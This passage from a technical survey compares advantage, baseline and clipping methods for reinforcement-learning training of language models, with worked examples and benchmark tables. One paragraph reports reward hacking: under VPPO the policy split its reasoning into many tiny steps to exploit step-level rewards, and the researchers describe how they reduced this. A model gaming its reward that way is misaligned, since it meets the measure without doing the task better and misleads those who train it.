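Sharing one advantage is a more serious problem for agents, which are models that act over many turns in an environment such as a website. As *TAPO* (2026) explains, agent training often treats each step as a separate sample but gives it the advantage of the whole attempt. A useful click in a failed attempt then receives the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure.

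VinePPO could address this by sampling new continuations from every step, but that is expensive when each attempt has dozens of steps. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, instead use the fact that agents often return to the same webpage or room. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

1. Sample several attempts at the same task from the same starting state, and calculate an advantage $A^E$ for each attempt, as in GRPO.
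2. Find states that occur more than once, within or across attempts, and group the actions taken there.
3. For each action, add up the later rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.
4. Subtract the mean of these returns in the state's group, and optionally divide by their standard deviation, to get a step advantage $A^S$.
5. Train each action on $A^E + \omega A^S$, where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step advantage. Feng and colleagues used $\omega = 1$.

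For example, suppose an agent shopping online chooses the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back, chooses the right item and buys it for a reward of 1. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" on the same results and eventually fails. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the three actions on the results page have returns of 0.86 for the wrong item, 0.95 for the right one and 0 for "next page". Subtracting the mean gives step advantages of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. The ranking is correct, but only the discount places the right item above the wrong one, and the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered.

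Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They trained Qwen2.5 models with groups of 8 attempts. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
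| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, with division by the standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, without division | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 7 to 14 points and needed no extra attempts. Its additional calculations took about half a second of each six-minute iteration. Removing either the attempt advantage or the step advantage lowered performance substantially, so local comparisons did not replace the overall result. Later research on agents, such as *State2State* (2026), uses GiGPO as an alternative to GRPO.

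These environments suit the method. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35 per cent of step groups contained only one action, partly because untrained agents often went round in circles. If no state recurs, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. GiGPO also needs a test of whether two states are equivalent, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A strict test misses matches when a page shows a different date or advertisement, while a loose one can group situations that only look alike. The agent's chance of success may differ between two identical pages if it has already found the right product in one attempt but not the other.

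### Traces that favour uncertain tokens

A written solution rarely returns to exactly the same state, so methods for mathematical reasoning need another way to choose which tokens deserve more credit. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own uncertainty. An eligibility trace is a fading record of earlier choices that lets each later learning signal update them too. Without clipping, PPO's updates with GAE can be written in terms of eligibility traces.

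The method of Mou and colleagues, S-trace, selects the 20 per cent of tokens in each answer with the highest entropy, where the policy spread its probability over many possible next tokens. Each token keeps its ordinary GRPO update, and selected tokens also receive credit from the tokens that follow. The weight of token $j$ is

$$\rho_j + \omega_j\sum_{t>j}\lambda^{t-j}\rho_t,$$

with $\gamma = 1$, where $\omega_j$ is 1 for selected tokens and 0 for others, and $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio. If clipping removes a token's direct update, later tokens can still pass credit back to it.

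When $\lambda = 0.9$ and the ratios are near 1, the sum is close to 9 for any token more than a few dozen places before the end. A selected token therefore has about ten times the weight of an unselected one, almost regardless of its position, and S-trace behaves mostly like GRPO with extra weight on uncertain tokens. It doesn't identify which of these tokens were good choices, because all tokens in an answer still have advantages of the same sign, positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong.

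With Qwen3-4B, S-trace solved an average of 64.7 per cent of problems within 16 attempts across five mathematics sets, 6.2 points more than GRPO. Selecting tokens at random instead of by uncertainty gave 61.1 per cent, so more than half of the gain depended on choosing uncertain tokens. Answers also became shorter. With Qwen3-1.7B, the gain was only 1.8 points. With Qwen3-8B, the average over three sets rose from 46.6 to 49.2, but the 2024 AIME score fell from 69.6 to 58.6.

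Giving every token a trace made training unstable, and gradients grew to about eleven times the size of S-trace's when $\lambda$ was 0.99. Mou and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models on mathematics, and they acknowledge that choosing tokens by entropy is a rule of thumb.

### Sparing the correct opening of a wrong answer

To treat good and bad steps differently within one answer, an algorithm needs information about where the answer went wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong answers from training and found that 88 per cent began with at least one correct step. On average, 34 per cent of the steps came before the first error.

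VPPO uses a process reward model to score each step of a wrong answer. The first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first error. Tokens before it receive a value of $\alpha = 0.5$ and later tokens receive 0, while all tokens in a correct answer receive 1. The algorithm averages these values within each answer, then subtracts the mean of the averages from every token's value.

The table shows the advantages in a group of four answers. One wrong answer has its first error halfway through, and any other wrong answer has its first error at the start.

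| Tokens | One correct answer in the group | Two correct answers in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.69 | +0.44 |
| Correct opening of a wrong answer | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Rest of a wrong answer | −0.31 | −0.56 |

A correct opening gains probability when success is rare and loses a little when success is common. For Qwen3-4B, which was already instruction-tuned, Liu, Yu and colleagues set negative advantages on correct openings to zero. VPPO also provides a learning signal when every answer is wrong, as long as some start correctly.

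In a preliminary test on the 2025 AIME, the model failed all 32 attempts at some questions. For eight of the 30 questions, it found a correct answer when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. This shows that the openings were usable, but the model sampled 32 continuations from each one, up to 1,024 per question, so some of the new successes might have come from the extra attempts alone.

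VPPO raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 33.7 per cent to 35.4 with Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.6 to 38.0 with Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.9 to 44.8 with Qwen3-4B. Scoring the steps increased the time per update by about a tenth. A larger reward for openings, with $\alpha = 0.9$, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base to 33.0 per cent.

The policy also learned to exploit the step markers. When the whole correct opening earned a reward, the policy split its reasoning into many tiny steps so that less correct text shared a step with the first error. In one example, it took 26 numbered steps to solve a problem that another version solved in four. Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the prompt. Average accuracy with Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.4 to 35.4 per cent. The method still depends on how the policy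 divides its text into steps.

### Standard deviations and uneven advantages

VPPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the answers' average values, because it can be tiny even when token values differ widely within each answer. Suppose four wrong answers have correct openings that cover 34, 32, 34 and 32 per cent of their tokens. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each token in a correct opening has a value of 0.5 and each later token has a value of 0, so the answers' average values are 0.17, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.16. Their mean is 0.165 and their standard deviation is 0.005. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would give each token in a correct opening an advantage of +67 and each later token −33.

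GRPO cannot produce such numbers when all tokens in an answer share one value, because it then divides the values by their own standard deviation. VPPO divides by the standard deviation of the answers' averages, which leaves out the variation between tokens.

The experiments fit this explanation. Adding the division to VPPO lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points with Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.1 with Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.6 with Qwen3-4B. In ordinary GRPO, keeping the division lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

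In GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences, as it does with graded rewards. If a state's group contains only the two visits from the successful shopping attempt, their returns of 0.86 and 0.95 become advantages of −1 and +1. Feng and colleagues found that dropping the division raised success on WebShop by 2.4 points with both models, but these gains were smaller than the variation between runs. It made little difference on ALFWorld.

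## Positive and negative advantages, clipping and reused samples

Besides reducing noise, a baseline determines the sign of each advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 trains the model only on correct answers, making them more likely, while a baseline of 1 trains it only on wrong answers, making them less likely. The group mean does some of both. When samples come from the current policy, a fixed baseline of 0 or 1 and the exact mean all give the same expected update. In practice they can produce quite different models, because batches are finite, steps are not tiny and many samples come from an older policy.

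### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so changing one of them changes the others. A language model computes a number for each token, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model sampled token $y$ and its advantage is $A$, the policy gradient with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

$$A\,(1-\pi_y)\ \text{ if } v = y, \qquad -A\,\pi_v\ \text{ if } v \neq y.$$

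Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern for an objective that differs by a factor common to all tokens. A positive advantage lowers the logits of all unsampled tokens, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. A negative advantage raises these logits, with the largest increases for the most probable tokens.

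Suppose the next word can be "add", "multiply" or "divide". The table shows the probabilities in per cent after one large step (a learning rate of 1 on the logits).

| Sampled word | Advantage | "add" | "multiply" | "divide" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | – | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| "add" | +1 | 74.1 | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| "add" | −1 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 12.0 |
| "divide" | +1 | 41.3 | 27.9 | 30.8 |
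| "divide" | −1 | 71.0 | 26.3 | 2.6 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties preserve variety while rewards reduce it. This is true for a common token such as "add". For a rare token such as "divide", a penalty reduces variety and a reward preserves it, because most of the probability that the penalty removes goes to the most likely token. Most sampled tokens are common, so the conclusion holds more often than not, but the exception matters for clipping.

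### Training on one sign only

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. One version learned only from the correct answers and another only from the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
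|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Learning only from mistakes nearly matched GRPO on single attempts and kept the original model's success rate over many. Learning only from successes cost the model almost 6 points on MATH at 256 attempts. (The AIME has only 30 problems, so 3.3 points there is one problem.)

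Maximising the total probability of correct answers, $p$, is mathematically the same as minimising the total probability of wrong ones, $1-p$, so the gap in the results must come from departures from the exact gradient. Noise is a likely cause. On a prompt that the policy always solves, training on correct answers still raises the probability of whichever ones it sampled, so the policy drifts towards some of them at random, whereas training on wrong answers produces no update. This fits the measured entropy, which fell quickly when training used only correct answers and stayed close to the original model's when it used only wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues also made several updates per batch and divided by answer length, and either practice makes the baseline matter.

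Mu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they trained reasoning models on only the positive GRPO advantages (correct answers) or only the negative ones (wrong answers). None of the three kinds of training improved a 7-billion-parameter model's 2024 AIME score, which was 55.3 before training, 54.9 after training on wrong answers only, 54.4 after training on both and 49.2 after training on correct answers only. On four test sets unlike the training data, the average score rose from 59.8 to 64.7 after training on wrong answers only or on both, and to 61.3 after training on correct answers only.

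Dropping either the positive or the negative advantages in GRPO also changes how much weight each prompt gets. In large groups, the positive half of the update is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times the gradient of the prompt's pass rate $p$, and the negative half is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times that gradient. These factors are 3 and 1/3 at a pass rate of 10 per cent, and 1/3 and 3 at 90 per cent. Mu and colleagues therefore compared emphasizing hard prompts with emphasizing easy ones, as well as comparing positive with negative advantages.

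### The same baselines on older samples

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes some mismatch between the policy that generates answers and the policy in training as inevitable in practical systems. Let $\mu$ be the older policy that produced the samples. If the algorithm doesn't reweight them by the importance ratio, subtracting $b$ from the rewards adds this term to the expected update:

$$-b\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big) = b\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta).$$

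The equality holds because $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\Vert\pi_\theta)$ is the average of $\log\mu - \log\pi_\theta$ over samples from $\mu$, and only $\log\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$. The update uses gradient ascent, so a positive $b$ pushes the policy away from its old samples and a negative $b$ pulls it towards them. When the two policies are equal, the divergence is at its minimum, so the term vanishes, which matches the neutrality result.

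Take the two answers worth 10 (A) and 11 (B), and suppose the old policy gave each a probability of 50 per cent while the current one gives B 70 per cent. On fresh samples, every baseline would give an average update of 0.21. On the old samples, the updates differ even in sign:

| Baseline | Average update | Probability of B if training continues on the old samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.85 | 52% |
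| 9 | −0.05 | 67% |
| 10.5 | +0.25 | 100% |
| 12 | +0.55 | 100% |

With no baseline, both rewards are large and positive, so training mostly teaches the policy to reproduce its old samples, and it can't improve much on them. A baseline of 12 carries a different risk because it makes both advantages negative, so training pushes the policy away from both answers. It pushes the policy away from the worse answer faster only if the probability of the better one isn't already too low. If B's probability had started below one third, training would have ended at A.

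### Baselines below the mean

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out where such training ends when each answer has its own logit. If $b$ is below the old policy's mean reward $V_\mu$, the final policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)\,(r(y)-b) - \tau\big)}{V_\mu - b},$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a verifier accepts two answers to a prompt, which the old policy gave with probabilities of 30 and 10 per cent, and rejects everything else. The mean reward is 0.4.

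| Baseline | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | 100% | 0% |

With all these baselines, the policy eventually stops producing wrong answers, but it keeps producing the rare correct answer only if the baseline is low. When there are many possible answers, the policy generally keeps several as long as the baseline is below the mean reward and collapses onto one when the baseline reaches it. The usual group-mean baseline is exactly at this threshold. A very low baseline avoids the collapse but slows learning.

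Arnal and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with rewards of +1 and −1, refreshing the sampling policy only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the group mean as the baseline collapsed, while runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable. The lower baseline also beat GRPO in this setting, though the researchers call for further tests. These conditions are much harsher than ordinary training, in which developers take perhaps one to four steps per batch, and the method uses neither importance ratios nor clipping. Even so, the group-mean runs collapsed only late in training.

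### Fading the penalty for old mistakes

The collapse has a simple cause. A policy can keep lowering the log-probability of an old wrong answer without limit, and the old batch keeps presenting that answer long after the policy has stopped producing it. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, remove this incentive by letting the penalty fade. Their method, TOPR, multiplies each term of the update by

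$$w(y) = 1 \ \text{ for a positive reward}, \qquad w(y) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right) \ \text{ for a negative one}.$$

A wrong answer that has become a tenth as likely receives a tenth of the penalty. Correct answers keep their full weight, so the policy can still learn from one that it now rarely gives.

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on answers generated in advance. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, then worsened until most of its answers lacked a readable result. PPO stalled because most samples soon fell outside its clipping range. TOPR kept improving and did better when the data included wrong answers.

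They then varied the baseline $c$. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a share $p$ of correct answers, the correct answers' share of the total weight is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)\,(1+c)}.$$

Subtracting the mean reward always makes correct answers account for 50 per cent of the total absolute advantage. TOPR performed best on GSM8K and MATH when this share was 10 to 20 per cent. If rewards are 1 and −1 and half the answers are correct, this requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, well above the mean of 0.

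This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues, who recommend a baseline below the mean. The recommendations differ because the algorithms differ in whether wrong answers lose influence as they become unlikely. If they do, a developer can emphasise them, but otherwise the extra weight on old mistakes drives the policy towards collapse. Neither result gives a baseline that suits every algorithm.

### What clipping does to each sign

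PPO and GRPO keep the importance ratio $\rho$ but clip it, and the effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

| Advantage | $\rho$ below $1-\varepsilon$ | $\rho$ within the range | $\rho$ above $1+\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Update continues | Update continues | No update |
| Negative | No update | Update continues | Update continues |

The upper bound on the probability ratio limits how much an update can raise a token's probability, and the lower bound limits how much an update can lower it. Clipping never blocks a step that would bring the ratio back towards 1.

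The same percentage limit allows rare tokens a much smaller absolute increase in probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 1 per cent stops gaining from a positive advantage when it reaches 1.2 per cent, while one at 85 per cent never reaches its limit, which would be 102 per cent. The upper bound therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones, and the policy's samples become more alike. To counter this loss of entropy, *DAPO* keeps 0.2 for the lower bound but raises the upper one to 0.28, a change it calls Clip-Higher. In DAPO's step-by-step comparison, this raised the AIME score from 36 to 38.

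*BAPO* (2025) tested loosening the upper and lower bounds separately. Raising the upper bound improved performance and counteracted the fall in entropy. Loosening the lower bound hurt performance and made entropy fall faster, because it let through more penalties on unlikely tokens. The "divide" example shows how this happens, since penalising the rare word raised the probability of the most likely word from 60 to 71 per cent.

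### Clipping whole answers or only their weights

Other developers changed what the algorithm clips. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO) that token ratios are too noisy to serve as weights. The reward belongs to the whole answer, but each ratio rests on one sampled token, and the noise accumulates over long answers. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks. A small update can change the routing and with it the token's probability. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

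$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/L}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens. Averaging keeps $s$ very close to 1, so GSPO's clipping range extends only a few ten-thousandths either side of 1. This narrow range still allows sizeable changes in an answer's probability, because a mean ratio of 1.0004 over 1,000 tokens makes the whole answer 49 per cent more likely. When an answer passes the limit, GSPO drops all its tokens from the update. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped far more tokens than GRPO but still learned more efficiently, and that it stabilised the training of mixture-of-experts models without special handling of the routing.

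The Chinese company MiniMax had a different complaint. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), it reports that clipping discarded the tokens that mattered most for reasoning, such as "however" and "wait". These words were rare in the original model, so their ratios passed the upper bound after the first update, and they contributed nothing to the later updates on the same batch. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, which made the loss severe. Its method, CISPO, limits the weight of a token but never removes the token:

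$$\operatorname{sg}\big(\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\; A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The operator sg (stop-gradient) treats the clipped ratio as a constant. A token therefore keeps contributing to the gradient however far its probability has moved. PPO's clipping can stop these contributions automatically, but CISPO relies on small steps and fresh batches instead. In MiniMax's test with Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half the training steps.

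### How correct answers become alike

Clipping can speed up the loss of variety, but it isn't the only cause. With pass-or-fail rewards, every correct answer in a group has the same advantage. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that a policy with one correct solution and a policy with a hundred equally likely ones both get the maximum reward. Which of these policies results therefore depends on the training process.

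It tends to favour concentration. Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities $\pi_1 > \pi_2$, and each has its own logit. With $K$ samples per update, learning rate $\eta$ and a shared advantage of $A^+$, the expected change in the logarithm of $\pi_1/\pi_2$ is

$$\eta\, K\, A^+\, (\pi_1 - \pi_2).$$

The more common solution is sampled more often, so its probability rises more and it is then sampled even more often. Even two equally likely solutions can grow apart in probability, because one will happen to be sampled more often in some batch. Once a solution's probability falls to 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of groups of 8 samples contain it. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of solutions in this way irreversible, and they observed the whole process in a small artificial policy with three correct outputs. In a language model, related prompts share parameters, so a method that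 is rarely sampled on one prompt may survive because it works on others.

The proposed remedy, UCPO, moves some of the advantage from common to rare correct answers without changing the total. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts and kept single-attempt accuracy competitive. The largest gain was 10 percentage points, or three problems, on the 2024 AIME with 64 attempts per problem. UCPO aims to make every correct answer equally likely. That is the safest choice if some solutions may later stop working, but it doesn't help a user who wants one clear proof, since clumsy correct proofs would be just as likely.

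*One Offset, Two Directions* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2026) addresses the same problem by changing the baseline. The method samples several strategies for each problem, generates 8 answers with each strategy, and shifts the baseline according to how well that strategy did. The better of its two versions lowers the baseline for successful strategies. If a strategy succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the group 40 per cent, a correct answer's centred reward rises from 0.60 to 0.705, and a wrong one's from −0.40 to −0.295. Across four competitions, Qwen3-8B-Base solved an average of 53.7 per cent of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 50.0 per cent without the shift. Ordinary GRPO without strategies reached 52.0 per cent, so most of the gain only made up for the loss from sampling by strategy. With a second model, Olmo3-7B-Base, ordinary GRPO was 2 points better on single attempts.

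### Quantiles instead of the mean

A quantile baseline replaces the group mean with the median or another quantile of the rewards. With pass-or-fail rewards, all the nonzero advantages for a prompt then have the same sign. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the median is 0, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones 0. If 6 are correct, the median is 1, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0 and the wrong ones −1.

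Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation for Entropy-Safe Reasoning*, use a quantile baseline to keep entropy from collapsing or growing out of control. The policy learns only from the rare successes on hard prompts and only from the remaining failures on easy ones. By Davis and Recht's result, the expected update on each prompt still follows the gradient of that prompt's pass rate, so the quantile changes how much each prompt is weighted and how noisy the updates are, but not what counts as success.

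### Failures that beat worse failures

When rewards have several levels, a wrong answer can have a positive advantage without any error in the reward. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards of 1 and 0.5 for right judgements and −1 and −2 for wrong ones. In one group, the mean reward was −1.125, so a wrong judgement with a reward of −1 had an advantage of +0.125. In one early batch, 18 per cent of all answers were wrong but had positive advantages.

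CoRPO sets the baseline to the group mean or a correctness threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0, the same wrong judgement has an advantage of −1. Once the group mean exceeds the threshold, it serves as the baseline as usual, and correct answers are measured against each other.

A policy that moves from −2 to −1 raises its expected reward, so rewarding the better failure isn't a mistake in itself. While group means stay below the threshold, CoRPO's baseline is constant, so on fresh samples its expected update has the same direction as the plain group mean's. The two differ in how they use a single batch. When all eight answers in a group fail, the plain group mean moves the policy towards the least bad of them, while CoRPO moves it away from all eight and towards answers it didn't sample. CoRPO also learns from groups in which every answer fails in the same way.

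CoRPO's measured benefit was small. After training on programming problems, models had an average accuracy on mathematics of 61.7 per cent with CoRPO and 60.2 per cent with GRPO, but their accuracy on programming was 65.5 per cent with CoRPO and 67.1 per cent with GRPO. After training on mathematics, models scored 0.2 points higher on programming with CoRPO than with GRPO, and 1.5 points lower on mathematics.

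### Improvement from random rewards

If rewards are assigned at random, the advantage is unrelated to the answer and the expected update on fresh samples is zero. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

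Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Within the clipping range, random positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above the upper bound, only negative advantages still affect the update, so the token loses probability. Below the lower bound, only positive ones do, so it gains probability. Rare tokens can easily cross the upper bound and very common ones cannot, so the net effect favours what the policy already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing program code, without running it, and is more accurate when it does. The share of such answers rose from 65 to over 90 per cent during training. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer gave consistent gains.

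Later work disputes both the gain and its cause. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH problems from their opening words, which suggests that the problems were in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (2025) supports the claim that clipping under random rewards makes the policy more deterministic, but finds that lower entropy alone doesn't improve accuracy. It also reports that random rewards can help even without contamination.

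Clipping may push a policy towards behaviour it already favours, but whether that raises the score depends on the behaviour and on what the model has memorised. A gain on Qwen models alone is therefore weak evidence for a new way of computing advantages unless researchers also train with random rewards for comparison. This caveat applies to the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, who trained only Qwen models.

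## What controlled comparisons find and what developers use

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that propose a method and test it against GRPO, often after changing several things at once. Other researchers have held the model, data and code fixed and changed one operation at a time. In these comparisons, the choice of divisor usually has little effect on accuracy, while the learning rate, prompt, clipping rule and even numerical precision can have a large effect.

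### Group, batch or no standard deviation

While developing its first reasoning models, Mistral compared dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the standard deviation of the minibatch (the answers used for one update), and not dividing them at all. *Magistral* (2025) reports no significant difference in test performance or in how much answers grew. It doesn't state the model, the number of runs or the compute used for this test, so small effects remain possible.

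Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared the same three options by training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with 768 answers per update and 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. The three versions again performed similarly, but batch-wide division was marginally better, so the researchers adopted it in their final recipe, ScaleRL.

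The choice mattered more in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems. Removing the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and more accurate on easy problems, but made little difference on hard ones. However, this test removed division by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not GRPO's group-level one. The batch's standard deviation falls as a model masters easy problems. If the share of correct answers rises from 60 to 95 per cent, it drops from 0.49 to 0.22, and dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 4.6 instead of 2.0, so a lower learning rate might have stabilised training just as well.

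The same researchers then used the group mean as the baseline and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. The batch's gave clearly better results with both base models (models without instruction tuning). They attribute this to smaller gradients. If they are right, the difference is again partly due to step size. Ge and colleagues found the opposite with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, so neither divisor is consistently better.

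Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation can harm training when there are several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and format, and averaged the results of five runs. Without the division, accuracy was 29.3 per cent, close to GRPO's 30.2, but none of the answers were correctly formatted, compared with 76 per cent under GRPO. A likely reason is that dividing magnifies the format reward in groups where correctness doesn't vary, and the model needed that larger reward to learn the format.

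### Ceilings and speed in ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether a change raises the level that training eventually reaches or only the speed at which it gets there. They fitted a curve to each run's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used, $R_0$ the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

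The experiments started from GRPO with DAPO's clipping and no KL penalty, then changed one element at a time. The largest improvements came from changing the numerical precision and the objective, not the divisor. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different token probabilities, which distorts the importance ratios. Using 32-bit numbers in the final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's clipped objective with CISPO or GSPO also raised it by a large margin.

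DAPO's averaging rule gave a higher ceiling than GRPO's or a mean over all tokens in the batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that DAPO's rule helped base models but GRPO's worked better for instruction-tuned ones, so the best rule may depend on the starting model.

Excluding uniform groups from the loss also raised the performance ceiling, even though no other groups replaced them. Responses in a uniform group all have zero advantage, but they still count in the average loss if the group stays in the batch. Excluding these groups therefore mostly keeps the update from shrinking as they become more common.

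Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Every version reached nearly the same ceiling, within the 0.02 error margin estimated from three repeats of the full recipe. The versions still differed in speed. For example, with the ceiling held equal, $B$ was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO's objective. A technique can thus look important when added to a weak baseline but contribute little to a strong one, because other techniques in the strong baseline already solve the same problem.

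Using larger groups and fewer prompts, with the same total number of answers, had no clear effect either. The ceilings were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595 for groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32. By comparison, allowing longer answers raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, and a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, reached 0.710.

### Four variants at one billion parameters

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) ran a much smaller test with OLMo-2 1B, a base model outside the Qwen family. Each run used 6,400 GSM8K questions and made 80 updates, each based on 32 groups of 8 answers. Hou trained every variant with two random seeds, which control the chance elements of a run, such as which answers are sampled.

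The four variants were GRPO dividing by a constant instead of the answer length, Dr. GRPO, MaxRL, and a version that reinforced only the better answers. Their average accuracies ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 per cent, and the two runs of each variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in its two runs, compared with 52.6 for a single run of standard GRPO.

Hou concludes that the differences between the variants are within seed noise. That is fair for Dr. GRPO's small lead, but not for the whole 4-point range. Even if every variant's two runs had differed by 1.8 points, chance would typically spread the four averages over only about 2 points. The weakest variant may therefore really be worse, at least in short runs with these settings.

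The learning rate and the prompt mattered far more. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, standard GRPO reached 52.6 per cent. At $3\times10^{-6}$ it had reached 45.4 per cent and was still improving when the run ended, and at $3\times10^{-5}$ it peaked at 47.8 per cent after 30 updates and then fell to 37.2. The prompt affected how often the model produced correct answers to learn from. With one prompt that had no worked examples, the untrained model solved 0.08 per cent of questions, so 99.4 per cent of groups of 8 would contain only wrong answers. With three examples in the prompt, it solved 18.3 per cent. When Hou trained with only the question as the prompt, one seed reached 8.9 per cent and the other 1.3.

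### Fresh and reused samples

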